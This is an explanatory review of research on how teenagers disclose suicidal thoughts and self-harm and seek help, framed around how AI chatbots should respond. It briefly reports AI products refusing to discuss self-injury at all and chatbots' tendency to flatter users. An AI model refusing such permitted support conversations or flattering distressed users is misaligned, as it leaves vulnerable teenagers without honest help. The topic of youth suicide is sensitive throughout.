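# How AI assistants should respond to teenagers in distress, given what is known about teen help-seeking

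## What help-seeking is, and where an AI assistant comes into it

In mental health research, help-seeking means trying to get assistance from outside oneself for a mental health concern. *Help-seeking measures in mental health* (Rickwood, Thomas and Bradford, 2012) gives this definition. It reviewed 316 articles for the Australian organisation beyondblue and found that most did not explicitly define the term. Interest in the subject grew out of the observation in medicine that people take only a small share of their symptoms to a doctor. In mental health, the shortfall is largest among young people. In Australia's 2007 national survey, 23% of men aged 16 to 24 reported a mental disorder within the past year, and only 13% of those men had sought professional help. Among women of the same age, 31% reported a disorder, and 30% of those women had sought help.

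Some teenagers with this unmet need now turn to AI assistants, general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) found that about one in five Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for mental health advice by November 2025. The companies behind these products therefore have to decide how a chatbot should reply when a fourteen-year-old writes that she wants to die, and what, if anything, should happen afterward.

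### The terms

*Disclosure* is telling another person, or a machine, about one's distress, self-harm or suicidal thoughts. A boy who texts a friend that he can't go on, and adds "don't tell anyone", has disclosed his distress without seeking help. A teenager can also seek help while holding back the main problem. For *Navigating self-injury in a digital world*, Ramirez, Barnas and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 American teenagers who injured themselves. One had gone to therapy but "had to be careful" there for almost the whole time, for fear of what a therapist must report about a minor.

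*Informal help* comes from friends and family, and *formal help* comes from professionals and services. Teachers don't fit neatly into either category, and Rickwood, Thomas and Bradford proposed the term "semi-formal" for help from professionals who have no set role in mental health care. They also included self-help, which can come from sources that don't involve another person. In 2012 that meant websites and online programs. A chatbot would fall into the same category today, though it fits poorly because a teenager can talk to it and get an answer.

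*Suicidal ideation* is thinking about ending one's life, with or without a plan. A student who thinks most nights that it would be easier to be dead has suicidal ideation, even if she has never considered how or when. *Self-harm* is deliberately injuring oneself, but definitions differ on whether it includes suicide attempts. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England's health service, counts any intentional self-poisoning or injury, "irrespective of the apparent purpose", so an overdose is self-harm whether or not the person meant to die. Ramirez and colleagues studied only injury without suicidal intent. The distinction can matter to teenagers. One participant had lied on every mental health questionnaire because the forms lumped self-injury together with suicidal thoughts.

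A *trusted adult* is an adult whom the teenager expects to listen and who can act, such as a swimming coach who will ring the school. It need not be a parent. Whitehead, Pringle and colleagues reviewed 192 studies for *The relationship between a trusted adult and adolescent health and education outcomes* (2019) and found no common definition. The adults were parents or other main carers in 38% of the studies and school staff in 27%. Ramirez and colleagues had a practical reason to distinguish trusted adults from parents. Their ethics board let teenagers take part without a parent's consent, because many had not told their parents, but each had to name a trusted adult whom the researchers could call.

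A *gatekeeper* is someone without clinical training who has learned to notice warning signs, ask about suicide and connect the person to professional help. Ferlatte, Gareau and colleagues, in *Key Components and Barriers in Web-Based Suicide Prevention Gatekeeper Training*, include parents and peers, so a classmate who notices the signs, asks about suicide and goes with the teenager to the counsellor's office qualifies. A *handoff* is the step by which a human takes over from the assistant. Giving the teenager a hotline number is only a referral. The handoff happens when the teenager calls and a counsellor picks up, or when the company's system contacts an adult who then responds.

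### How a teenager gets from trouble to help, or doesn't

Debra Rickwood and colleagues had earlier proposed a model of help-seeking as a process in which something private is gradually shared with another person. *Young People's Online Help-Seeking and Mental Health Difficulties* (Pretorius, Chambers and Coyle, 2019) sets out the model in four stages. The young person notices symptoms and judges that they may call for help; puts them into words; knows of a source of help that is available and within reach; and is willing to disclose to that source.

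A hypothetical fifteen-year-old girl who hurts herself during exam weeks may never see this as a problem. It gets her through the week, it stops when the exams end, and she thinks of it as a habit like biting her nails. One teenager in the Ramirez interviews described self-injury as a bad habit and "not really that big of a deal". Rickwood, Deane and Wilson (2007), in *When and how do young people seek professional help*, treat the failure of young people and their parents to recognise a problem as a major factor in who gets help.

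Suppose that by spring she does think something is wrong. When her mother asks, she says she is tired, because she has no better word for it. Another interviewee reported "a lot of trouble identifying my emotions". With her therapist, she often could not remember how she had been feeling, and an app that prompted her to log her mood helped.

Or the teenager can describe her distress but doesn't know where to go for help. She has never met the school counsellor and thinks hotlines are only for people who are about to die. One participant in the interviews never looked for resources, assuming there were none.

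A teenager may also know where the counsellor's room is and still walk past it. "You know that they have to tell other people," one teenager said of confiding in anyone. Suicidal thoughts seem to make this last stage harder. Rickwood, Deane and Wilson cite two Australian studies, one of university students and one of adolescents, in which those with more severe suicidal thoughts had weaker intentions to seek help and were more likely to say they would go to no one. The studies measured intentions, not behaviour, but they suggest that the teenagers in most danger may be among the least likely to ask for help.

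Real cases are less orderly than this. *Autonomy versus support* describes the model as non-linear, with a decision at every stage, and a scoping review, *Mental Health Problems among Young People*, found no fixed sequence in young people's own accounts. The model in *Help-seeking before and after episodes of self-harm*, a study of English school pupils, covers the time before and after self-harm, so it allows for a pupil who tells someone only afterwards.

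An assistant can be involved at any of these points, most obviously in finding words. Liu and Ishfaq (2026), in *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?*, asked 17 Americans aged 18 to 25 to sketch what a chatbot should do in situations such as being afraid to tell someone close about their mental health. Participants wanted to use it to sort out their thoughts and rehearse the conversation. One had told a chatbot how the other person usually reacts, then asked for wording that would not provoke them and a way to end the conversation if necessary.

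The four-stage model of help-seeking has a weakness at the willingness stage. A girl who types everything into a chatbot has noticed the problem, put it into words, found a source of help and been willing to use it. By the model's definition she has completed all four stages, even though nobody who could do anything about the problem knows about it.

A central disagreement in this subject is whether talking to an AI assistant brings a teenager closer to seeking help from a person or replaces that help. Older research on websites and forums is mixed. Pretorius and colleagues report two studies in which young people who had gone online about self-injury or suicide were significantly less likely to have told someone offline. They also report one in which young people who sought help online for self-injury had a stronger intention to see a professional than those who did not. These findings don't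 establish causation, and all of this research predates current chatbots. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a study of AI users with suicidal ideation and other mental health concerns, drew on Reddit posts and a survey, but could not determine from either whether AI had replaced other support or whether people had used it because they lacked other support.

### Part friend, part service

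Like a friend, an AI assistant can be reached late at night, when counsellors have gone home and parents are asleep. Two studies in the Pretorius review found that most online help-seeking happens after 11 p.m. *Teens are turning to AI chatbots for emotional support* (2026), by two psychologists and a child psychiatrist, gives the hypothetical example of a girl awake at 2 a.m. over a problem with a friend. She opens an app rather than wake her parents, and is asleep twenty minutes later. Moore, Kelly and Dvir, who wrote the paper, consider this pattern very common.

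An assistant also can't ground a teenager, ring the head teacher or have her admitted to hospital. *Self-Harm and Suicide in Young People*, a brief from the International Association for Suicide Prevention, lists parents' reactions and hospitalisation against one's wishes among the fears that keep young people silent. An assistant is easier to talk to than a friend in one respect, because she can't wear it out. The respondents in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, who were not specifically teenagers, most often said they used AI because of the interpersonal downsides of telling people. Fear of judgement or misunderstanding came next, at 53.0%, well ahead of being unable to afford care, at 30.7%. "You can rant guilt free to a bot," one teenager told Ramirez and colleagues. Liu and Ishfaq see a drawback in this, since friendships also involve giving support back, and a chatbot gives a young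 person no practice at it.

In other ways the assistant is closer to an adult service. It can explain what a counsellor does or which hotline serves which country, which most fifteen-year-old friends can't. The company that runs it sets the rules for its replies, can scan conversations for signs of danger, and may have to answer to regulators and courts for what it did or failed to do. But the assistant's knowledge does not amount to clinical training, and Moore and colleagues point out that the general-purpose tools most teenagers use were not designed or validated for mental health support. The company's duties also conflict with the assistant's friend-like role. From the girl's point of view, an assistant is safe to confide in as long as nothing she types leaves the conversation. Once the company may contact a parent, she has the same reason to be careful with the assistant as with a therapist.

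An AI assistant is not in the room with the teenager. A friend might notice that a girl is wearing long sleeves in June, and a counsellor might see that she is shaking. In an ordinary text chat, the assistant has only her typed words, which may not reveal that she is fifteen. It also can't sit with her until her mother arrives or walk her to the counsellor.

The safety protocol for the Ramirez interviews relied on those missing abilities, since each step needed a person who knew whom to call. A licensed clinical social worker ran every interview and was ready to ask a standard set of suicide-risk questions on the call. If a teenager reported suicidal thoughts together with a plan and intent, the team would connect them to the national crisis line and then contact a guardian. If the risk was low, the teenager and researcher would write a safety plan together.

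Teenagers vary in whether they prefer support from people or from AI. In *Adolescents’ Perspectives on Uptake, Engagement, and Implementation*, an interview study about a planned digital program, participants consistently preferred a real professional to AI support. Yet one of the Ramirez interviewees found ChatGPT "more personable" than 988, the American crisis line. The young people in *Young people's perceptions and recommendations for conversational generative artificial intelligence* (2026) particularly valued the option of using a non-judgemental system before they met a professional.

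### Three design questions, and what could answer them

One question is what the assistant should say, including how it words its reply, whether it asks directly about suicide, whether it names an adult, and whether it continues the conversation. Teenagers have complained of opposite failures. One told Ramirez and colleagues that AI therapy products refused to discuss self-injury at all, and another said that in a very intense moment the advice was to confide in a friend or keep a journal.

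Unlike an adult, who can book a therapist alone, a fifteen-year-old usually depends on a parent for access to care and may be hiding the problem from that parent. An AI assistant's reply can take this into account only if the company first finds out, or guesses, how old the user is.

Another choice is how to involve an adult. The teenager can contact one themselves, perhaps with the assistant's help in planning what to say, or the company can do it for them. This choice affects the other two, because a teenager who expects an alert to their parents may stop typing or give a false age, and then even the best reply won't reach them.

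No single kind of study can answer all of this. McBain and colleagues surveyed 1,009 people, 58.4% of those invited, to estimate how many young people use chatbots for advice and how often. Most users rated the advice at least somewhat helpful, but the researchers caution that such ratings may reflect chatbots' tendency to flatter. A survey taken at one moment also makes it hard to separate cause from effect. If teenagers with a trusted adult are doing better, the adult may have helped, or teenagers who are doing better may find it easier to get close to adults. In interviews, teenagers can explain their reasons in their own words, but the interviews give little indication of how common those reasons are. All 21 participants in the Ramirez study had also come through an online mental health screener, so they were probably readier than most to look for help.

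If researchers randomly choose which schools run a program first, a later difference between the schools is good evidence that the program had an effect. What the researchers measured also matters, because a student who ticks "I would tell an adult" may never tell one. These school trials test how people help each other, so applying their results to AI assistants requires an argument by analogy.

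In a scripted test, researchers send prepared messages to chatbots and score the replies. *Evaluating the Clinical Safety of LLMs* (2025) included a message written as if by a pupil whose teacher was asking for nude pictures. Across the test, every reply from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini encouraged the user to seek help, and one reply to the pupil urged telling a trusted adult immediately. The test is good evidence of how those models worded their replies at the time, but it can't establish whether a child would have told anyone, because no real child took part.

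Court records can contain what a real teenager typed over weeks or months and how the assistant replied, in more detail than any survey. But a conversation normally reaches a court only after someone has died or come to harm and a family has sued, and each side's lawyers choose which passages to present. Such records can prove that a particular failure happened and show how it unfolded. They can't show how often such failures happen, because conversations that end with a teenager going to a parent for help don't normally reach a court.

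## Surveys and interviews on whom teenagers tell and why

School surveys reach teenagers who never appear in clinic or court records. Pisani, Schmeelk-Cone and colleagues (2012), in *Associations Between Suicidal High School Students’ Help-Seeking and Their Attitudes and Perceptions*, surveyed 2,737 students at 12 American high schools in rural or underserved communities. Of these students, 381 (14%) had seriously considered suicide in the past year. Among those 381, 23% had told an adult, 29% had sought an adult's help, and 15% had done both.

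About 87 students told an adult about their suicidal thoughts and about 110 sought help, but only about 57 did both. So about 30 students told an adult without thinking of it as asking for help. For example, a girl whose mother finds her diary may admit to everything and only want the conversation to end. Another 50 or so sought help without telling an adult about the suicidal thoughts. Some may have gone to the counsellor about panic attacks without mentioning these thoughts, or started to explain and lost their nerve. About 240 students, nearly two thirds, neither told an adult nor sought help.

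If an assistant asks "are you getting any help?", a teenager could therefore truthfully say yes even if their counsellor knows about their panic attacks but not their suicidal thoughts. In an emergency, asking whether any adult knows about the suicidal thoughts is more useful.

Pisani and colleagues counted students as help-seeking only if they had told an adult and saw themselves as seeking help. This small group resembled classmates without suicidal thoughts on every measure of attitudes and social support. Students were more likely to tell an adult and seek help if they believed adults would respond to a suicidal student, were willing to override a friend's request for secrecy, and felt engaged with their school. These attitudes may have led students to speak up, or a teacher's kind response may have produced the attitudes.

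### Whom they tell

*The Relationship Between Family Dynamics and Help-Seeking and Disclosure of Adolescent Self-Harm* (Hammond, Gravel and colleagues, 2025) used a survey that Canada's statistics agency designed to represent all of Ontario. It covered 359 teenagers aged 14 to 17 who had seriously considered suicide or had harmed themselves without suicidal intent in the past year. Of those with suicidal thoughts, 33% had told no one, 53% had told someone outside the family, and 15% had told a parent or other relative. Of those who had self-harmed, 24% had told no one, 51% had told someone outside the family, and 24% had told a parent or other relative. Families may have heard about self-harm more often because a parent can notice a cut and ask about it.

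The Ontario interviewers worked in family homes, and a parent had to agree to the survey. *Characterizing Silence* (Spears, Shin and Cha, 2025) tried to reach teenagers who would avoid a study like that by advertising on Instagram, keeping the survey anonymous and not requiring a parent's consent. Of the 154 Americans aged 13 to 17 in its analysis, all with a history of suicidal thoughts, 28% had told no relative, friend or partner. That is slightly too high as a rate for suicidal teenagers in general, because the analysis left out 30 respondents who had told everyone in their lives. It also left out 7 who said they had no one. Including both groups, and assuming those seven had told nobody, the share is 26%, close to the 22% that Fox and colleagues found in another American sample.

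Whom teenagers tell also depends on what they have to disclose. For *What happens when you tell someone you self-injure?*, Hasking and colleagues (2015) surveyed Australian adolescents. The Trevor Project, an American organisation for LGBTQ young people, analysed its 2019 national survey. For *Characteristics of Disclosure of Suicidal and Nonsuicidal Behaviors in a Clinical Sample*, Brausch, Kalgren and Howd (2024) questioned 100 patients aged 12 to 17 at an American crisis unit. Every figure in the table is a share of the teenagers who had told at least one person. The Ontario figures and the Trevor Project's figure for parents come from dividing or multiplying the published percentages.

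| Survey | What they disclosed | Told a friend or other peer | Told a parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasking and colleagues | Self-injury | 69% | 27% |
| Hammond and colleagues | Self-harm without suicidal intent | 68% (anyone outside the family) | 32% (any relative) |
| Brausch and colleagues | Self-injury | 25% | 49% |
| Hammond and colleagues | Suicidal thoughts | 78% (anyone outside the family) | 22% (any relative) |
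| The Trevor Project | Suicidal thoughts | 80% | 28% |
| Brausch and colleagues | Suicidal thoughts | 54% | 26% |
| Brausch and colleagues | Suicide attempt | 37% | 54% |

In three quite different samples, roughly a quarter of the teenagers who had told anyone about suicidal thoughts had told a parent. The crisis unit sample differed from the others on self-injury and attempts, which parents there knew about more often than peers did. But a parent or guardian had to accompany each patient at admission, and some parents presumably knew because they had found the injury or the pills.

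In older research, teenagers mostly tell friends first. Drawing on several studies, including Eskin's 2003 study of Swedish and Turkish adolescents, Brausch and colleagues estimate that 69% to 80% of those who disclose tell a peer. Michelmore and Hindley reviewed the research on help-seeking for suicidal thoughts and self-harm in 2012. Bilello, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Friendship and self-harm*, cite that review for the finding that teenagers who self-harm tend to confide in friends first, and sometimes only in friends.

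Even teenagers who are seeing a mental health professional often don't tell that person about suicidal thoughts. *Non-disclosing youth* (McGillivray, Rheinberger and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 513 Australians aged 16 to 25, with a median age of 17, who had both had suicidal thoughts and seen a mental health professional in the past year. Of these, 191 (39%) had never told the professional about the thoughts, though 111 of the 191 had told someone else. Some may not have had suicidal thoughts while they were in treatment, since both questions covered a whole year. Still, when a teenager tells an assistant "I have a therapist", the therapist may not know about the suicidal thoughts.

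Differences between girls and boys in disclosure are smaller and less consistent than one might expect. In Ontario, 9% of girls with suicidal thoughts had told family, compared with 24% of boys, but the groups were so small that the difference was not statistically significant. Hasking and colleagues found no difference by sex or age in whether students had disclosed self-injury. However, *Twelve-Month Suicidal Symptoms and Use of Services Among Adolescents* lists being female, being older and having more severe suicidal behaviour among the known predictors of receiving professional care.

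People in these samples rarely kept a suicide attempt secret. At the crisis unit, 41 of the 43 patients who answered the question about an attempt had told someone, compared with 57 of 69 for suicidal thoughts. In the Australian survey, people who had attempted suicide had about three times the odds of having told their clinician. Frequent thoughts without an attempt may be easier to hide. The American teenagers who had told no one reported more frequent suicidal thoughts than those who had told some people, but about as many attempts.

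### Why they keep it to themselves

Reviews largely agree on what keeps young people from seeking help. In a 2010 review of 22 studies, Gulliver, Griffiths and Christensen found that young people most often named stigma and embarrassment, trouble recognising symptoms, and a preference for relying on themselves. A larger review by Radez and colleagues (2021) added practical obstacles to professional care. *Evaluating suicide attitudes and suicide literacy in adolescents* (2023) cites that review in naming waiting lists, cost, concerns about confidentiality and autonomy, and bad earlier experiences as barriers. The paper identifies stigma and poor knowledge of mental health as two of the most common barriers that could be changed.

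Most of that research concerns going to a professional, but Spears and colleagues asked teenagers why they had not told someone close to them about their suicidal thoughts. Each teenager picked the person with whom they most often shared intimate things but who did not know about the suicidal thoughts, then rated possible reasons for not telling them from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely). Not wanting to worry the person had the highest average rating, at 3.17. Fear that the person would think of them differently averaged 2.63, and fear of judgement 2.53. Fear of hospital averaged 1.86, and not wanting anyone to interfere with a future suicide plan averaged only 0.86.

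Spears and colleagues use the heading "self-reliance" for not wanting to worry the person, look weak or unstable, or damage the relationship. The label is a little misleading, because these reasons all concern how the news would affect the other person or the teenager's standing with them, not a belief that one ought to cope alone. Respondents who had told nobody scored higher on this group of reasons. They also felt closer to the person they had picked than the other respondents did to theirs. The researchers suggest that closeness may make a teenager more afraid of being a burden. If so, telling a girl "your mum loves you and would want to know" could give her another reason to say nothing, even if it is true.

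The wish to cope alone also appears elsewhere, often alongside a judgement that the problem is not serious enough to need help. In the Australian survey, 81 people said suicidal thoughts interfered with their lives less than other problems did, 80 expected the thoughts to pass, and 74 said they had become a normal part of life. People who give these reasons have noticed the thoughts but do not see them as something to report, and that judgement matters as much as pride. The same seems true of milder problems. In *How to Link Assessment and Suitable Interventions for Adolescents*, a survey of 4,124 students aged 12 to 17, 60% felt no need for outside help with their feelings or behaviour, 31% had considered it, and only 9% had sought it in the past six months.

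Fear of losing control of the information matters most when the listener is a professional. In the Australian survey, the most common reason for not telling a clinician was concern that the clinician would not keep the matter confidential, which 133 people ticked. If only the 191 who had kept quiet answered that question, as the questionnaire's design implies, that is about seven in ten of them. A promise of confidentiality was also the change that most respondents (66%) said would make them more likely to tell. This ranking may not apply to friends and family, because the American teenagers ranked fear of hospital or forced treatment much lower when the listener was someone they loved, and the two surveys asked different questions of different age groups.

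Teenagers also expect a bad reaction when they tell someone. Brausch and colleagues cite research in which adolescents saw their parents' responses as either overreacting or dismissive. Some parents do at first mistake self-harm for attention-seeking and later regret waiting. Hedeland and colleagues studied adolescents in hospital after a suicide attempt and found that 62.5% had tried beforehand to talk to their parents about their feelings and felt unheard. The fear of a bad reaction sometimes comes from experience. In the Australian survey, 25 people had come away upset after telling a professional and did not want to do it again.

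Shame is harder to isolate, because someone who is ashamed of cutting herself will expect others to be disgusted by it, and a questionnaire records both the shame and the expected disgust as fear of judgement. Spears and colleagues report from earlier work that adolescents from racial minorities were more worried about negative reactions than white adolescents, and more resistant to intervention. They link this to mistrust of the mental health system.

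#### What parents have a right to know

The developmental psychologist Judith Smetana has asked adolescents and parents which parts of a teenager's life parents are entitled to ask about. Adolescents tend to accept that parents have a say in health and safety, such as drinking or drugs, and feel more obliged to tell them about these matters. They regard friendships, private feelings and how they spend their free time as their own business, while parents think they should have more say in these areas than their children accept.

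Suicidal thoughts fall on both sides of Smetana's distinction between safety matters and private ones. A father sees them as a matter of life and death, and therefore his concern, but his daughter may think of them as the most private thing she has. An assistant might get further by talking with her about safety (who could help her get through tonight, whether there are pills in the house) than by asking her to tell it everything she feels. This suggestion extends Smetana's distinction, which she did not develop for suicidal teenagers.

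Stattin and Kerr surveyed Swedish 14-year-olds and their parents for *Parental Monitoring: A Reinterpretation* (2000). They found that parents' knowledge of their children's lives depended mostly on what the children chose to tell them, and much less on the parents' questions and rules. Researchers had often taken such knowledge as a sign that parents were watching their children closely. The study covered everyday whereabouts and activities, so it offers only indirect evidence about suicidal thoughts, which a parent may need to know about even if the child won't volunteer them.

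### Help-negation

Psychologists use the term help-negation for a fall in people's willingness to seek help as their suicidal thoughts grow. The two Australian studies that Rickwood, Deane and Wilson cited found this pattern in people's intentions to seek help. Wilson, Rickwood and colleagues also measured intentions in *Adolescent barriers to seeking professional psychological help for personal-emotional and suicidal problems*. They gave 608 high school students a questionnaire about barriers and about how likely they were to consult a professional. But a student who ticks "extremely unlikely" when calm may still call someone in a crisis.

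Studies of what teenagers actually did show a less consistent pattern. *Suicidal Feelings Interferes with Help-Seeking in Bullied Adolescents* found that students with mild suicidal feelings were slightly more likely to have sought help than students with none (an odds ratio of 1.19, where 1 means no difference). But among bullied students, those with mild suicidal feelings had about half the odds of having sought help, and those with serious suicidal feelings about a third, compared with those who had no such feelings. Bullying seemed to make students more likely to seek help only when they were not also suicidal.

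A study of Asian adolescents who had attempted suicide, *Temperament, parenting, mental disorders, life stressors and help-seeking behavior*, found no significant difference between them and a comparison group in whether they had sought help, but those who had attempted suicide had used counsellors and telephone hotlines more. The Australians who had told their clinicians also had more severe suicidal thoughts than those who hadn't, though everyone in that survey had already reached a professional.

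Eskin found that Swedish adolescents who had disclosed their suicidal thoughts had lower levels of them than those who hadn't. Severe thoughts may have kept people quiet, or telling someone may have brought relief, and a questionnaire filled in afterwards can't show which. Spears and colleagues favour the second explanation for their own result, suggesting that teenagers who tell nobody miss support that might have made the thoughts less frequent.

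The evidence for help-negation is decent for intentions and for some groups, but suicidal teenagers don't always behave that way. It is still reason enough for an assistant not to wait until a teenager asks for help. In the Australian survey, 61 people said one reason they hadn't told a professional about their suicidal thoughts was that the professional had never asked, and 54% of the whole sample said that being asked would make them more likely to tell. They were talking about clinicians, but the point probably applies more widely.

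### What friends do when they hear

*A systematic review and narrative synthesis exploring the relationship between friendships* (Bilello, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) covers 90 studies of friendship, self-harm and suicidal thoughts among people aged 11 to 25. When researchers described a hypothetical friend in trouble, adolescents commonly said they would talk to the friend and tell an adult or a health professional. Young people who had actually been in this situation had listened to, comforted and distracted their friend, and helped with practical things. Most had also wanted to involve an adult, but they were hesitant because they doubted that adults or institutions would handle it properly and did not want to betray their friend's privacy.

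Friends who hear these disclosures don't often tell anyone else or suggest going to an adult. Brausch and colleagues cite a study by Berger and colleagues in which only 12% of peers who had heard a disclosure suggested telling a parent, relative or teacher. School programs try to close this gap by training students.

Part of the trouble is that friends, like the teenager in distress, may not recognize the problem. For *Friendship and self-harm*, Bilello and colleagues interviewed nine British psychology students, all women aged 18 to 20, who had supported a friend through self-harm in their teens. They had known their friends well but still missed the signs. During a conversation about self-harm, one girl mentioned the possibility of hurting herself, but her friends did not take it as a warning. After finding out, one of those friends told her, "I wouldn't expect someone like you to do it".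 The friend probably meant it kindly, but a teenager already worried that people will think of her differently would take it as confirmation that they do.

Once they knew, these young women gave hugs, checked in, learned which remarks to avoid, and tried to be available without pressing for details. One described being "less of a friend" and more like a therapist, and another had become the only person her friend could talk to. The sample was nine psychology undergraduates who volunteered to discuss the subject, so they were probably more conscientious than most, and friends who backed away are missing. But supporters across the interview studies in the larger review described the same burden. They reported worry, sadness, shock and helplessness, and felt responsible for something they did not know how to handle. Some also said the friendship had grown closer and that they had learned a lot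 about mental health.

Comfort from a friend does not reliably help the teenager who disclosed. In Hasking's Australian study, adolescents who had told a peer about self-injury reported a decline in social support over time. At the crisis unit, patients who had told peers about a suicide attempt had lower self-acceptance than those who had told only other people. Brausch and colleagues suggest that the peers' reactions may have hurt, or that teenagers who already thought little of themselves may have turned to peers for reassurance. Their groups were small, and only 13 patients had told peers about an attempt.

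The listener also faces some risk. The review found that a friend's self-harm or suicide attempt predicts a young person's own, in some studies even after allowing for individual risk factors, but evidence on the cause is limited. Friends may influence one another, and teenagers who are already struggling may also seek each other out.

#### Co-rumination

Friends can discuss a problem so often, and in such a way, that the talking adds to the problem, a pattern researchers call co-rumination. *Problem Talk in Adolescence*, a study of how co-rumination develops, describes two people going over the same problem at length, speculating about it, encouraging each other to keep talking, and dwelling on how bad it feels. Co-rumination tends to go with closer friendships but also with more symptoms of depression and anxiety.

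Until recently, most questionnaires asked only about "your closest friend", so they could not distinguish teenagers who confide in many people from those who dwell on problems with a few. Malamut and Andrews (2026), in *Identifying Problem-Talk and Co-rumination in Adolescents’ Social Networks*, asked 579 Finnish pupils (average age 14) to name every classmate with whom they discussed problems or feelings. The pupils then rated how true certain statements were of each classmate they named, such as that the two talked at length whenever either had a problem. About 22% named nobody, and 56% named two or more.

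Pupils with more confidants had no more symptoms of anxiety and depression than other pupils, and there was some evidence that they had fewer. Pupils who co-ruminated more with their confidants, going over problems repeatedly and dwelling on bad feelings, had more symptoms. Both groups felt closer to their friends. The study can't establish whether the co-rumination or the symptoms came first, since unhappy pupils have more problems to discuss, and it left out friends in other classes or schools. Still, the results suggest that how pupils talk about their problems matters more than how many people they confide in.

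Other results complicate the warning. In *Perceived Support from Best Friends and Depressive Symptoms During Adolescence*, support was associated with rising symptoms over time in pairs of friends who were relatively depressed at the start, and with falling symptoms in pairs who were less depressed. The researchers suspected co-rumination but had not tested for it. Van Zalk and Tillfors (2017), in *Co-rumination buffers the link between social anxiety and depressive symptoms*, surveyed 526 adolescents three times and found that co-rumination with online friends weakened the link between social anxiety and later depressive symptoms among the more socially anxious. For a shy teenager with few people to talk to, the benefit of talking about problems may outweigh the harm of doing it too often.

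Online friends may be the nearest human comparison to a chatbot, but a chatbot can keep this kind of talk going longer than a friend, who eventually gets tired or changes the subject. An assistant that responds to the same quarrel every night with sympathy and a request for more detail would fit much of the description of co-rumination, except that it has no troubles of its own to add. None of these studies involved chatbots, so they don't show whether the symptoms would follow. A cautious designer could still have the assistant detect when a conversation is repeating itself and turn to what the teenager might do or whom else they could tell.

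### Whether teenagers really prefer friends

Most of the surveys above asked teenagers whom they had told, not whom they preferred to tell. The answers depend on who was around, who had seemed safe, and sometimes who had found out, so they don't directly show that teenagers prefer to tell their friends, as is often claimed.

Teenagers' access to trusted adults varies widely between schools. For *Peer-adult network structure and suicide attempts in 38 high schools*, Wyman, Pickering and colleagues asked 10,291 American students to name their close friends and the adults they trusted. Peter Wyman told WXXI News, a public broadcaster in New York State, that in some of those schools as few as one student in ten could name a trusted adult on the staff, while in others more than half could. In schools where few students can name one, a student who tells a friend may have no one else to tell.

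Home life is also related to whom teenagers tell. In Ontario, teenagers with suicidal thoughts whose families had more trouble communicating and making decisions were less likely to have told a relative and more likely to have told someone outside the family. How warm and attentive parents said they were day to day made no measurable difference. In *Help seeking in school by Israeli Arab minority adolescents*, about 35% of students who did not feel comfortable at home had consulted someone at school about their problems, compared with 25% of students who felt comfortable at home but were at high risk of emotional and behavioural problems, and 14% of those who felt comfortable and were at low risk. Some teenagers with difficult homes evidently do turn to adults elsewhere when one is available.

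Friends don't come first in every study. *Young people's disclosure of suicidal thoughts and behavior* (Davies, Veresova and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 44 studies of people aged 12 to 25. According to Brausch and colleagues, that review consistently found that parents were the main confidants for suicidal thoughts, followed by friends and then professionals. *Disclosure of suicidal ideation and behaviours* (Hallford, Rusanov and colleagues) pooled 94 studies of people of all ages and also found higher figures for family than for friends, although it could not compare the two directly. These results may differ from the surveys in the table because of the mix of countries, ages and clinics, or because of how the questions were worded. A girl whose mother discovered her self-harm without being told would answer no to "Did you tell your parents?" but yes to "Do your parents know?"

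Teenagers' reasons for telling someone also seem to affect whom they tell. Brausch and colleagues report that Pisani's students were two to five times more likely to have told an adult than a peer when they were looking for help. About two thirds of those who told an adult did so to get help. A teenager may have no general preference, and go to a friend for company and to an adult for action. In *Characterizing Silence*, the closest person the teenagers had not told was a parent or another relative in 69% of cases. These teenagers were already sharing intimate things with someone at home but were holding this one back.

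The evidence somewhat favours the view that many teenagers have no suitable adult in mind, or are afraid of worrying the one they have, over the view that they simply dislike telling adults. Even in the Trevor Project's sample, where 63% of those who disclosed had told an adult, more had told a peer. If the first view is right, an assistant might help by asking who has been easy to talk to before and what the teenager fears would happen, whereas repeatedly suggesting an adult would do little for teenagers who simply dislike telling one.

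All these numbers depend on what young people were willing to report. Several samples consist largely of girls and sexual minorities, because those were the people who answered the advertisements. The surveys miss teenagers who scroll past an Instagram advertisement because it mentions suicide. They also exclude teenagers who have died by suicide, and Hallford and colleagues found that disclosure was less common among people who died by suicide than in community samples. The surveys may therefore underestimate how many of the teenagers in greatest danger tell no one.

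Surveys and interviews are weakest on what happens after a teenager tells someone. Davies and colleagues found few studies of how a young person experienced the listener's reaction, or whether it affected later attempts to get help. *Lived experiences, barriers, and facilitators of voluntary non-suicidal self-injury disclosure among adolescents* (He, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) is a plan to review teenagers' own accounts of disclosing self-injury, published before the formal searches had begun.

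## What school programs teach friends to do

Friends rarely suggest talking to an adult, and they rarely tell one themselves. *'teen Mental Health First Aid'* (Hart, Mason and colleagues, 2016) cites a survey in which 534 people aged 12 to 25 had tried to help someone with a mental health problem in the past year. Only 15% of them had encouraged the person to get professional help, and 3% had told someone else, such as an adult. The paper also cites research in which young people who had been suicidal were less likely than others to tell an adult about a suicidal friend. A suicidal teenager who confides in a classmate because the classmate has also been suicidal may therefore have chosen someone less likely than others to tell an adult.

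School programs try to change how classmates respond to a student in distress. In *A Guide for Schools on Student-Directed Suicide Prevention Programs*, Krantz, Stanko-Lopp and colleagues (2023) identified 12 programs that teach students directly, have at least one controlled study behind them and use materials available to American schools. Some train students to recognize danger and get an adult. Others try to build coping skills, friendships and trust in adults before anyone is in danger.

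### Spotting danger and fetching an adult

Signs of Suicide (SOS), an American program from MindWise, is for grades 6 to 12, roughly ages 11 to 18. It takes one class period, and teaching it requires no special training, according to SOS Signs of Suicide's *About the Program*. Students learn three steps with the initials ACT: Acknowledge the signs of suicide in a friend, show the friend that you Care, and Tell a trusted adult. The signs in MindWise's *SOS for Parents & Caregivers* (2020) include talk of death, sounding hopeless or trapped, and major changes in behaviour, appearance, eating or sleep.

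In the lesson, students watch short videos in which actors respond to a troubled friend in right and wrong ways, then discuss them. Next, each student fills in a brief depression questionnaire, scores it privately and reads advice that depends on the score. Nobody collects the forms. Before leaving, every student writes on a slip whether they would like to talk to an adult and hands it in.

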